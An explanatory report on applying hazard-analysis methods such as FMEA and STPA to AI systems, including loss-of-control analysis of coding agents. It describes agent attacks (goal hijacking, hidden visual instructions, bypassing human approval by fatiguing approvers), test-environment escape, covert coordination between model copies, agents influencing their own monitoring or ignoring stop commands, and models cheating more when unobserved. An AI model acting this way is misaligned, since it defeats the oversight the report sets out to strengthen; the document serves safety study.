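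The smallest parts of the network itself are its weights. A weight is a single number, like a resistance, so its failures are just as easy to list: it can be zero, too high or too low. Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve (2015), in *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing*, studied weights that become zero, which can happen when hardware breaks. They wanted to define failure modes and their effects, but found this extremely complicated because a network's elements depend so heavily on one another. They therefore broke connections at random in simulations and measured what happened.

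Randomly damaging a network gives only a rough picture of its reliability, as Kulakov and colleagues acknowledge. The effects of several faults do not simply add up, and a network may perform well until the damage reaches a threshold and then fail abruptly. Earlier work they review found that one type of network could tolerate losses of up to 40%. Most rows in an FMEA of single weights would therefore probably contain "no noticeable effect", and the FMEA for a model with 70 billion weights would have 210 billion rows.

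The larger problem is that a weight has no correct value other than the one training gave it. A table of weight failures can cover hardware faults that corrupt the trained values. But if a model explains how to build a bomb while every weight has its trained value, the table doesn't cover that failure.

### The trained model as one component

Analysts can instead treat the whole trained model as one part. This works best for a classifier, which chooses one label from a fixed set. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) applied FMEA to models that recognise traffic signs. One of its two image datasets, from Germany, has 43 kinds of sign. Each kind can be mistaken for any of the other 42, which gives 43 × 42 = 1,806 possible confusions.

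Gao and colleagues rated each failure by multiplying its probability by its severity. They left out the usual rating for detection because the system works in real time. Misreading a 20 speed limit sign as a 70 could make the car speed, whereas misreading a school crossing sign as a cycle crossing sign matters less, since both mean the driver should take care. They used the ratings to weight the votes of three models.

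This list comes from the structure of the task and is complete for pictures of those 43 signs. It has no row for a sign outside the set or for an advertisement that looks like a sign. Such an analysis can also exclude hazards by assumption. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), which places a trained sign detector in a fault tree, assumes for simplicity that the camera works, the data arrive uncorrupted, and the scene contains nothing else that could be mistaken for the sign. Any of these assumptions may be false on a real road.

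In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki developed a version of the method for perception, called classification FMEA. They trace a wrong label from the perception system to the car's controls, and consider deliberate attacks as well as cases in which the classifier is unsure. In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues show where classification FMEA could fit in a safety case. Their top claim sets a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception, and they divide this limit among patterns that combine a driving scenario with a sequence of errors. In one pattern, a car waiting to turn left fails to detect an oncoming vehicle for several frames. The argument needs a guarantee that the pattern includes every dangerous misperception in that scenario, and they suggest classification FMEA as part of the evidence.

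The safety case also needs an allowance for crashes outside all the patterns:

limit for all crashes ≥ limit for unlisted crashes + sum of the limits for listed patterns

Salay and colleagues suggest basing the allowance for unlisted situations on a US government classification of the situations that precede crashes. The classification covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles, so the remaining 0.6% would be the starting point. They state their main assumption, that data on human drivers also apply to automated cars. This seems doubtful, because a car with a learned detector might brake for a picture of a pedestrian on the side of a bus. So they can derive the possible misperceptions partly from the structure of the task, but their list of scenarios comes from experience with human drivers.

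Timing complicates the list further. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that missing an obstacle in one frame may be harmless, because the car can brake harder afterwards, but missing it repeatedly can cause a crash. Over 30 frames, there are 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible sequences of hits and misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima make this manageable by grouping sequences, for example by the total time for which the detector misses the obstacle, which makes sense because engineers know how cars brake.

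A general-purpose language model has no fixed set of labels, and engineers have no equally good way to group its replies by harm. If analysts treat the whole model as one component, its main failure mode is "harmful reply", which is about as uninformative as the guide word "other than" was in the HAZOP of an assistant.

### Harm without a failed component

Car makers have two international standards because failures are not the only source of hazards. As Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain, ISO 26262 deals with departures from specified behaviour. ISO 21448 adds "functional insufficiencies", meaning an inadequate specification or technology that does not perform well enough. For example, a detector may work as designed but have too short a range for the roads where people use it. In *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees*, Zeller likewise argues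 that analysing failures is not enough for systems that use AI, and puts both kinds of cause in one diagram.

A detector that is required to find 99% of pedestrians and finds 99.5% meets its specification but still misses one pedestrian in 200. One could count every miss as a failure anyway, which would keep the premise that hazards come from component failures but remove most of its value. Analysts can write "misses a pedestrian" in the table before they know anything about the model, but they need tests to find out which pedestrians it misses. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) therefore combines an FMEA-like table for a pedestrian detector with analysis that works backwards from failures found during validation.

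*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that engineers often exclude an AI component from rigorous safety evaluation when a fault analysis rates it "QM", meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. But a component with this rating can still have functional insufficiencies that lead to hazards.

Harm can also come from a combination of reasonable steps. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure. A language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician follows it and does the wrong thing, though no single component appears to have failed. Analysts could add a row for "retrieves an old document", but they have to look at how the parts interact to see why it matters, which is the purpose of STPA.

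### The pipeline around the model

FMEA can also cover the process that produces a model. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release. It describes each step as a function, such as "validate data", so analysts can tell when the step has gone wrong. For example, if data collection takes too long, the seasons may change and the model may learn from outdated conditions.

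The steps come from the structure of the process, but the failure modes and remedies come largely from practice. Schmitt and colleagues say that machine-learning experts typically know the remedies already but apply them when a model performs badly, not as part of a safety analysis. Their template could make this work more consistent, but some of its rows have the same completeness problem. For example, the remedy for "incomplete or insufficient data collected" is to collect a wide variety of scenarios, especially rare events, and a team can't check that it has done so without knowing which rare events matter. A team could also carry out all eleven steps properly and still produce a model with a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for.

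People belong on the list as well. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, treat a trained model as one step in a clinic's workflow. They borrow the approach from radiation therapy, where clinics safely use machines with far too many components for anyone to consider each one. They argue that bad outcomes often come from the workflow and not from a technical failure, so they begin with a map of the whole process. (Researchers have tested FMEA in hospitals.)

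Somebody still has to decide how much of the system the analysis covers. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) contains three FMEAs of the development of text-to-image models, each with a different scope, and cautions that the choice of scope can change the results drastically. This problem doesn't arise for a resistor, because everyone agrees on its boundaries.

### Failure modes of AI agents

An AI agent uses a model to plan and carry out actions through software tools. Pan and colleagues propose an "AI-FMEA" for agents with four levels: technical components, the loop in which the agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct, and networks of agents together with their governance. It covers twelve failure modes, each with typical causes, signs by which engineers might detect it, and controls. The signs of "memory poisoning", for instance, include repeated unsupported statements, and the controls include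 filters on what enters the memory.

The four levels structure the table, but no rule exists for deriving the twelve modes from them. "Tool failure" follows easily from an agent having tools. "Evaluation-containment failure", in which an agent under test gets out of its test environment, seems to come from recent incidents that Pan and colleagues cite. "Emergent pathology" in groups of agents covers conformity, deadlock and patterns that look like collusion, and could cover much more.

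Experience is not a sound basis for the list, because the records of AI failures are not as good as those for resistors, as Pan and colleagues make clear. People who report AI failures rarely record how much the system was used, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. Changes to the model, its documents or its tools can also make earlier evidence invalid, whereas a resistor catalogue remains useful because next year's resistors will be much like this year's.

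Microsoft published a list of failure modes for traditional AI systems in 2019, according to its *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). In the 2025 white paper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues listed 27 failure modes and said that the list was not exhaustive. They used what they call a failure mode and effects analysis. They interviewed outside developers, consulted teams across Microsoft, reviewed designs and research, and tried to make real systems fail. They identified five abilities in which failures were likely: autonomy, observing the environment, acting on it, memory, and collaboration.

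Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories after another year of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The tests had confirmed some of the original predictions, contradicted others, and exposed failures nobody had anticipated.

| Added in 2026 | What happens | Closest earlier idea |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A tool description from a third party contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour | Malicious code in ordinary software |
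| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task give the agent a different goal | Agent compromise |
| Trust escalation between agents | A compromised agent claims permissions that it does not have | Agent impersonation |
| Visual attack | Text that people cannot see on a screen gives the agent instructions | Instructions hidden in documents |
| Contamination of a session | Information planted early on biases later steps, none of which looks wrong by itself | Memory poisoning |
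| Plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the standard ways of connecting agents to tools | Function compromise |
| Disclosure of capabilities | The agent reveals its tools or the rules for human approval | Leaked prompts in chatbots |

Several of the seven additions refine entries in the original list of 27, so their number does not measure how much the first list missed. But Microsoft says that the visual attack had no meaningful precedent in the first version, although "observing the environment" was one of the five abilities. The attack fits under that heading in hindsight, but the heading had not led the analysts to list it separately. The disclosure of capabilities shows a different weakness, because leaked prompts were already a familiar failure but had mostly caused embarrassment in chatbots. In agents, they became the first step in many of the red team's most damaging attacks.

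Developers can use these lists to decide what to test, and Microsoft recommends that they go through every category for their own system. But the lists contain known problems, so developers who check every category still could not claim that the structure of an agent allows no others.

### Could features serve as components?

Single units in a neural network often don't correspond to anything a person would recognise, but researchers can find patterns of activity across many units, called features, that do. They commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe the model's internal activity using a few patterns at a time from a large dictionary. If the dictionary were a parts list, analysts could ask what would happen if each feature were active at the wrong time, inactive when needed, or too strong.

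*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that would fit such a table, with a component, a way for it to fail, and a harmful effect. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features make the model decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a name is familiar but the model knows little about the person, the familiar-name features can still suppress the default, and the model makes up an answer.

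However, a parts list shouldn't depend on who draws it up. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders with different random starting values. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared across runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that features can also break down further, and split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It is unclear when an analyst would have reached the real components.

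Lindsey and colleagues also said that their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A feature's label describes what researchers have seen activate it, not a function it was designed to perform. If the feature activates somewhere unexpected, the model may have made a mistake or the label may be wrong.

Better dictionaries might solve some of these problems, but it would still be doubtful that hazards come from component failures. When a model gives accurate instructions for making a poison, its chemistry features have probably worked well. For now, features seem more useful for finding the causes of known failures. Mercolli and colleagues give interpretability a similarly limited role, as something to consider when rating a model's risks.

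### Parts that somebody specified

FMEA still gives good support for claims about the conventional parts around a model. Suppose a filter checks each of an assistant's replies before the user sees it. The filter can give no verdict, a late verdict, a wrong verdict, or a verdict on the wrong reply. If it gives no verdict, for example because it is overloaded, the surrounding software may silently send the reply unchecked. An analyst can find this flaw from the design, and the developers can fix it by holding back any reply that has no verdict.

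Human approval should have its own row. Microsoft's red team bypassed it more consistently than any other safeguard, partly by wearing people down with requests and partly by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. An analyst could have listed "approves without reading" as a failure mode in advance. Microsoft now advises developers to show the approver a summary based on what the tools will do, not on the agent's description.

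As with the refund tool, the team can do this analysis without knowing how the model works, because it only has to ask whether one broken part would let a harmful output through. A thorough FMEA can support the claim that no single failure among the listed parts disables a control without anyone noticing.

The support is weaker if the filter is a learned model, as many are. It can still fail in only two ways, by passing a harmful reply or blocking a harmless one, so the list of its failure modes is complete. But the team cannot tell from that list which harmful replies the filter will pass.

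## Does STPA cover the hazards of AI systems inside organisations?

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts identify commands that would be unsafe in some context, whether a person, a team or a computer gives them, and then ask what could lead to those commands. In this way they can find possible accidents in which no component fails.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes one such accident. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. The sensors also normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) breaks the accident down into an unsafe command (turning off the engines in flight), the false belief that the craft was on the ground,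 and the misleading feedback that produced this belief. STPA analysts try to work out such chains before an accident happens.

### From losses to loss scenarios

The handbook sets out four steps:

1. The analysts list losses, which are outcomes that the people responsible for the system want to avoid, such as deaths. They then list hazards, meaning states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as an aircraft coming too close to objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards, because reviewers find it harder to see what is missing from a longer list.
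2. They draw a control structure, which is a diagram of who or what controls what. Arrows pointing down are control actions, such as commands, and arrows pointing up are feedback. Each controller has a "process model", which is its picture of the thing it controls.
3. They look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context because a controller gives them or fails to give them.
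4. They look for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might have no effect.

In the third step, the analysts check each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. One of the handbook's examples is a controller that automatically brakes an aircraft after landing.

| Way of being unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | It does not brake after landing |
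| The controller gives the command | It brakes during a normal take-off |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | It brakes too long after touchdown |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

In one loss scenario for the missing command, the wheel-speed signal may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working. The controller then treats the aircraft as stationary and does not brake.

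### What the four ways cover

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible because the division is almost purely logical. A command is either absent or present, and one that is present can be wrong for the situation (including in its strength or direction), badly timed, or of the wrong duration. An analysis of n control actions has 4n cells to consider, so a reviewer can check coverage as easily as in a HAZOP.

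To get from a full table to a complete list of hazards, the team needs three more premises:

- the analysts started with the right losses and hazards;
- the diagram includes every control action that matters;
- the analysts thought of every context in which each control action is unsafe.

The four types don't help much with identifying contexts. A cell can hold any number of contexts, and an analyst who has written "during a normal take-off" has no rule for deciding whether there are others.

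The premise about hazards matters most for completeness, because the hazards are an input to the table. The table mainly helps analysts find causes of hazards they have already listed. It also gives them a partial check on the list, since every unsafe control action has to lead to a listed hazard. If an analyst finds one that doesn't, Leveson and Thomas advise considering whether a hazard is missing. But this check only works if the analyst can see that the control action is unsafe without help from the list.

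In the insulin pump example, STPA would readily identify ways the pump could deliver too much or too little insulin. An allergic reaction to the casing involves no command, so the analysts would have to think of it in the first step. According to the handbook, control structures also usually leave out purely physical relationships, such as the spread of fire between neighbouring parts.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* depends on its starting list in the same way. It assumes somebody has already modelled the threat and identified 18 hazards, then focuses on one of them and develops loss scenarios for four selected unsafe control actions. The paper suggests using STPA to check the coverage of an existing safety case, and the method seems well suited to finding causes missing from the case. But the demonstration does not test whether the 18 hazards were the right ones.

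### A coding agent inside its developer

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analyse a whole organisation, a company where an AI agent that the company developed writes code. The agent may be able to change the company's software and infrastructure, and perhaps even its own training and evaluation. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt such changes in time to prevent serious harm. They reconstructed a generic company from public documents, and they assume that it already has monitoring, human review of code and restrictions on what the agent can run.

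Carlucci and colleagues began with six losses to the developer: intellectual property, adherence to ethical standards or safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They chose this viewpoint to keep the analysis manageable and note that harms such as deaths belong to a higher level, where society is the stakeholder. A team that started from society's losses would probably have listed different hazards.

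Their eight hazards are:

- the agent has more permissions than its task requires;
- the company uses the agent's output without effective independent checks;
- only automated systems filter important monitoring data before people see it;
- the safeguards do not match the model's real abilities or autonomy;
- the agent works on problems beyond those for which the company has validated it;
- the agent acts faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene;
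- the agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that people use to judge it;
- the company comes to depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state.

These hazards concern the company's permissions, review procedures and dependence on the agent, so testing the model alone would not reveal most of them.

For the STPA, Carlucci and colleagues drew a diagram with three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. One unsafe control action they list is the safety team stopping the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. This could happen because the team's decision procedure is slow or because a warning arrives late. In both cases the stop command works, and the fault is in how the company organised its use.

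### Gaps in the published arrangements

Before analysts can check a control action, they need to know who is supposed to take it. They can check this in a description of a planned system using a related method, system-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA). AI companies don't publish such a description in a single document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from published safety frameworks, risk reports and legislation. They then turned it into a table with 21 rows, each listing a controller, a control action, the thing being controlled and the feedback.

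They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. For four of the control actions, the public documents do not name anyone to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the model's use inside the company;
- pausing or restricting the model;
- reporting incidents to the regulator.

The documents also describe several technical restrictions but do not specify who writes and updates the rules for them. They name an executive who can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but they name nobody who can cut back its use.

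Carlucci and colleagues say that these are gaps in the public record. A company may well have someone in charge of pausing a model and not have published this. But an outsider assessing a safety case can't rely on an arrangement that nobody has described.

STECA helps with completeness because each row needs four entries, so a missing controller leaves a visible blank. It works less well for a control action that none of the documents mention, because that action may not have a row at all.

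### Safeguards that weaken in ordinary use

The third method, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), is for finding harm that arises from normal variation in how people and machines work, without any one of them failing. Carlucci and colleagues described the company's use of the agent as six linked activities, including writing code, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and setting policy. They then asked what would happen if several of these varied at once, each within acceptable limits. They found four patterns:

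- **Drift:** over months, staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove alerts that seem useless, while the amount of code to review grows. The same pressure to work faster weakens several safeguards together.
- **A change of model:** the company installs a new model, but its monitoring still suits the old one.
- **Saturation:** as the agent's code, tests and documentation accumulate, they become the standard by which people judge its later work.
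- **Anchoring:** reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code and tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

Carlucci and colleagues link all four patterns to hazards already on their list. FRAM therefore added new ways the eight hazards could arise, but no new hazards. This is only weak evidence that the list was complete, because the same people ran the three methods in parallel and could adjust each one based on the others.

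FRAM also assumes that people and systems do their best in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an AI agent that deliberately works against its safeguards. FRAM analysts are supposed to watch how people really work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only published descriptions of how the work should go to work from. They say developers would need to check against operational data whether the patterns occur.

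### How much depends on who draws the diagram

Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same documents. They call their findings "one defensible application" of each method. Even their own models of the same company differ widely, with three controllers in the STPA diagram and 15 in the STECA model, which lists monitors, reviewers and technical restrictions separately.

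The simpler diagram has seven control actions, which gives 7 × 4 = 28 cells. The 21 rows of the STECA table would have given 84 cells. A team could report full coverage in either case. Carlucci and colleagues simplified the diagram to keep it readable and describe the results as exploratory.

Some of the 28 cells also show how much depends on the analysts' judgement, since analysts can consider a cell and still leave out something that belongs there. For example, the safety team can replace a harmful output with one from a more trusted model. Carlucci and colleagues list two ways this could be unsafe, but neither involves timing. A replacement that arrives after someone has used the harmful output seems just as dangerous as a late stop command, which they do list.

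Carlucci and colleagues also used one language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, which the team checked, and another to sort them into 35 general types. The scenarios followed a scheme that separates a controller's bad decisions from misleading feedback, commands that do not get through, and systems that do not respond as expected. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents this more formal approach partly as a way for reviewers to find gaps, but the approach does not guarantee that every scenario in each class has been found. Carlucci and colleagues warn that language models can skew which scenarios people consider, and they describe the results as candidates rather than a complete list.

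Involving people who see the system from different positions can improve the diagram. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) did this for a tool that helps a Dutch city's caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The tool, which the city describes in a public register of its algorithms, applies written rules, so it is not a learned model. Eight people from the city administration, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices (which handle citizens' complaints) helped map how the tool was used and governed.

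The participants' contributions revealed hazards that de Troya and colleagues could not have identified from the register alone, such as people being unable to contest a wrong decision. An ombudsman deals with the appeals process every day, but an engineer could easily leave it off a diagram of the software. The study does not show how many hazards a ninth participant would have added.

### Responsibilities that nobody holds

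Assigning responsibilities matters for teams of AI agents as well as for companies. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 12 tasks, agent teams were better than single agents at achieving business goals but less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates why.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. The lowest possible average cost was therefore:

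(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

Since no program could meet both goals, the agents had to choose between them. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. One agent in the team managed the project and gave each of the other eight a part of the program to write.

The teams generally wrote programs that missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap in the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 points with two other Claude models, and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

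Much of the difference seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across the five models, single agents had an estimated advantage of 24 points, which fell to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three behaviours. The behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

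This is fairly strong evidence for the sepsis task, with some reservations. Another Claude model read the transcripts and judged what the agents had done. It had to quote evidence, but it knew each run's outcome, which may have influenced its judgements. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models came from Anthropic.

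STPA can account for this kind of hazard. Leveson and Thomas tell reviewers to look for gaps in controllers' responsibilities, and diffusion of responsibility is one of Carlucci and colleagues' 35 types of loss scenario. An analyst who drew a diagram of the nine agents would probably notice that nobody had the job of checking the finished program.

A reviewer would find it harder to tell from the diagram whether a remedy works. In one version of the experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues told each of the eight coders that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. A reviewer would have found no gap in that arrangement, but it did not reliably bring the teams up to the level of a single agent. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write a safety specification for everyone.

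The gap also varied by model. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task but the smallest, at 3 points, on the news task. Analysts can use a control structure to see where responsibility might lapse, but they need tests to find out how a particular model behaves there.

### Controllers that nobody designed

*An STPA Primer* (2013) justifies looking for accidents in advance partly on the grounds that people designed and documented the structure of engineered systems. Engineers can write down every command the aircraft's brake controller can give and the information it needs, such as whether the aircraft has landed, but they can't do this for a trained neural network.

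In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Their example is a drone that delivers parcels in a forest. Because a single network turns sensor readings into actions, they divide the mission into three phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) instead of drawing the usual control structure. They look for unsafe actions in each phase, then search for loss scenarios by experiment, varying conditions such as sensor noise, delays and wind. They use the results to change the training, then repeat the analysis.

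Coverage here means how much of a chosen range of test conditions the team has tried. This is useful to know, but Senczyszyn and colleagues say it gives no formal guarantee about the network. People also still choose the conditions and write the list of hazards. The drone's three hazards are coming too close to an obstacle, not reaching the destination, and not recovering from an excessive manoeuvre. A parcel that falls on a passer-by does not clearly fit any of them, and more flights in strong wind would reveal this hazard only if somebody recorded what happened to the parcel.

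The phases also come from successful flights of a drone with one mission. A general-purpose assistant has no comparable sequence of phases, so analysts would again face the problem of listing its tasks.

A harder case is an AI system whose goals differ from those its operators assume. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides a table of prompts for this and other causes of lost control. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) The prompts cover how an advanced AI system could cause trouble at each part of a control loop. For example, the system might follow a stop command only when doing so suits its own goals, or process information much faster than the person overseeing it.

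STPA can accommodate such a system because, as Leveson and Thomas emphasise, a control arrow does not imply that commands will be obeyed. Analysts can therefore ask what would happen if the agent ignored a command, even if they don't know why it would. This is an advantage over FRAM, which assumes that everyone is doing their best.

The analysis is much less informative about the agent's own actions. Carlucci and colleagues' table gives specific contexts for the human engineer's stop command, such as a model that no longer responds to messages. The agent's action "write code" is unsafe when the code contains security vulnerabilities, backdoors "or other harmful content". The last phrase has the same weakness as HAZOP's "other than". If the agent has an ability that nobody knows about, the corresponding action may be missing from the diagram, in which case the analysts will not check it in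 any of the four ways.

Barrett and colleagues do not claim that their framework finds every hazard, and they know of no hazard analysis technique that guarantees this. They leave open whether the framework can apply to AI systems at least as capable as people. They suggest that trying to apply it could be useful even if the attempt fails, since a team that cannot draw an effective control structure for a planned system has a reason not to build that system.

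### Missing channels and changing structures

Analysts may also miss a connection that nobody intended. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company that fitted its cars with anti-theft devices that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion set off the devices, and the stranded cars halted the ferry service. Neither the ferry operator nor the rental company had an obvious reason to draw an arrow from the ferry to the car before this happened, although it is easy to draw one afterwards.

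STPA is better at finding missing feedback than unintended channels. If a controller needs to know whether an aircraft has landed, analysts can see that the diagram lacks a landing signal. They can't derive an unintended channel this way, because it serves no controller's stated responsibility. AI agents can create such channels through shared files or websites. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that copies of a model in separate test runs used public code repositories to coordinate. Separate diagrams of the runs would not have shown this link.

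The structure can also change after the analysis. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, the project manager decided how to divide the work, so responsibilities could differ from one run to the next. Analysts could draw the arrangement of one manager and eight coders in advance, but not the exact division of work. Barrett and colleagues exclude multi-agent systems, self-modifying systems and systems with no single controller from their study.

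A company can reduce these problems by enforcing the diagram. It can give agents only the communication channels that the analysts drew, fix who is responsible for the final check, and require a new analysis before anyone adds an agent or a permission. The analysis then applies to the system that people actually use, if the restrictions hold. The company needs separate evidence that they do, such as security tests that look for channels missing from the diagram.

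## How can hazards be identified when capabilities are discovered and not designed?

HAZOP, FMEA and STPA all begin with something people wrote down, such as an intended flow, a component's function or a command. Analysts then identify hazards by asking how the real system might depart from it. Developers of frontier models, by contrast, mostly train a model first, then test what it can do and tends to do, and then ask which of those abilities and tendencies could hurt somebody.

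*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* contrasts analysis that starts from hazards with analysis that starts from capabilities. Engineers who analyse a syringe pump start from a hazard, such as a wrong dosage rate, and trace it to basic faults like a sticking valve. Google DeepMind's safety framework started from four areas of capability: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Whether a capability does harm depends on how it is used, so in conventional terms these are neither hazards nor failure modes. A model that can acquire computers and run more copies of itself might use them to look for signs of cancer, or to draw pictures of cats.

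To make a complete hazard list, a developer would therefore have to find every dangerous ability or tendency, and then think of the circumstances in which each one leads to harm. Testing mainly helps with the first step.

### How ISO 21448 changed the question for cars

Safety engineers traditionally assumed that a system is safe if it works as intended. Automated driving made this hard to defend. ISO 21448, the car standard that added functional insufficiencies to faults, is about the "safety of the intended functionality" and divides driving scenarios into four groups:

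| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A dry, empty road in daylight | Low sun that blinds the camera |
| Unknown | An untested junction that the car would handle well | A polished tanker that reflects the road, if nobody has thought of it |

Engineers deal with known unsafe scenarios by improving the car or restricting where it may drive. They look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. The standard requires them to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, not that no unknown unsafe scenarios remain.

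This replaces the claim that all hazards have been found with a claim about how often unsafe scenarios occur. If a car drives n kilometres without meeting an unsafe scenario, and those kilometres are independent samples of normal driving, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate of unsafe scenarios is below about 3/n per kilometre. (If the rate is p, the chance of meeting none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.) Three million kilometres without an unsafe scenario would support a rate below one per million kilometres.

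The calculation works only if the test drives resemble how customers will drive. Carmakers can defend that assumption because they specify the roads, speeds and weather for which they designed the car. Developers of a general-purpose assistant have no comparable limits on how it will be used. Some users will also deliberately search for inputs that make the model fail.

### Can a behaviour specification serve as design intent?

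Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. These documents look like the design intent that a HAZOP team would need. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* summarises an early Model Spec as containing objectives (such as benefiting humanity), rules (such as protecting people's privacy) and default behaviours.

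A precise clause can produce a useful test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the constitution's request that Claude behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". The obvious deviation is a model that behaves differently when told about a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) in effect tested for this on a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

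Most clauses are much broader. "Benefit humanity" has nearly the same problem as "a correct, honest and safe reply" in the earlier HAZOP exercise, because almost any harm counts as a deviation. Good qualities can also work against each other. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company wanted ChatGPT to be useful, supportive and respectful, and that each of these qualities can have unintended side effects.

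A behaviour specification also leaves out what the model is able to do. It can set out how the model should respond to a request for help with a dangerous virus, but not whether the model knows enough to help. It describes the aim of training, not the result. Developers can usefully check that every clause has at least one test, but full coverage of the specification doesn't mean the tests cover everything the model can do.

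### Capability evaluation, red teaming and automated audits

Developers and outside testers use three main methods to search a trained model. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do when it tries:

1. The testers choose a dangerous ability and a set of tasks that represent it, such as breaking into a simulated company network.
2. They try to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They give it suitable tools, instructions, computing time and repeated attempts, and often switch off its safeguards.
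3. They score the results against human performance or a threshold set in advance.
4. If the model succeeds at everything, they look for harder tasks, because only failures give an upper limit on its ability.

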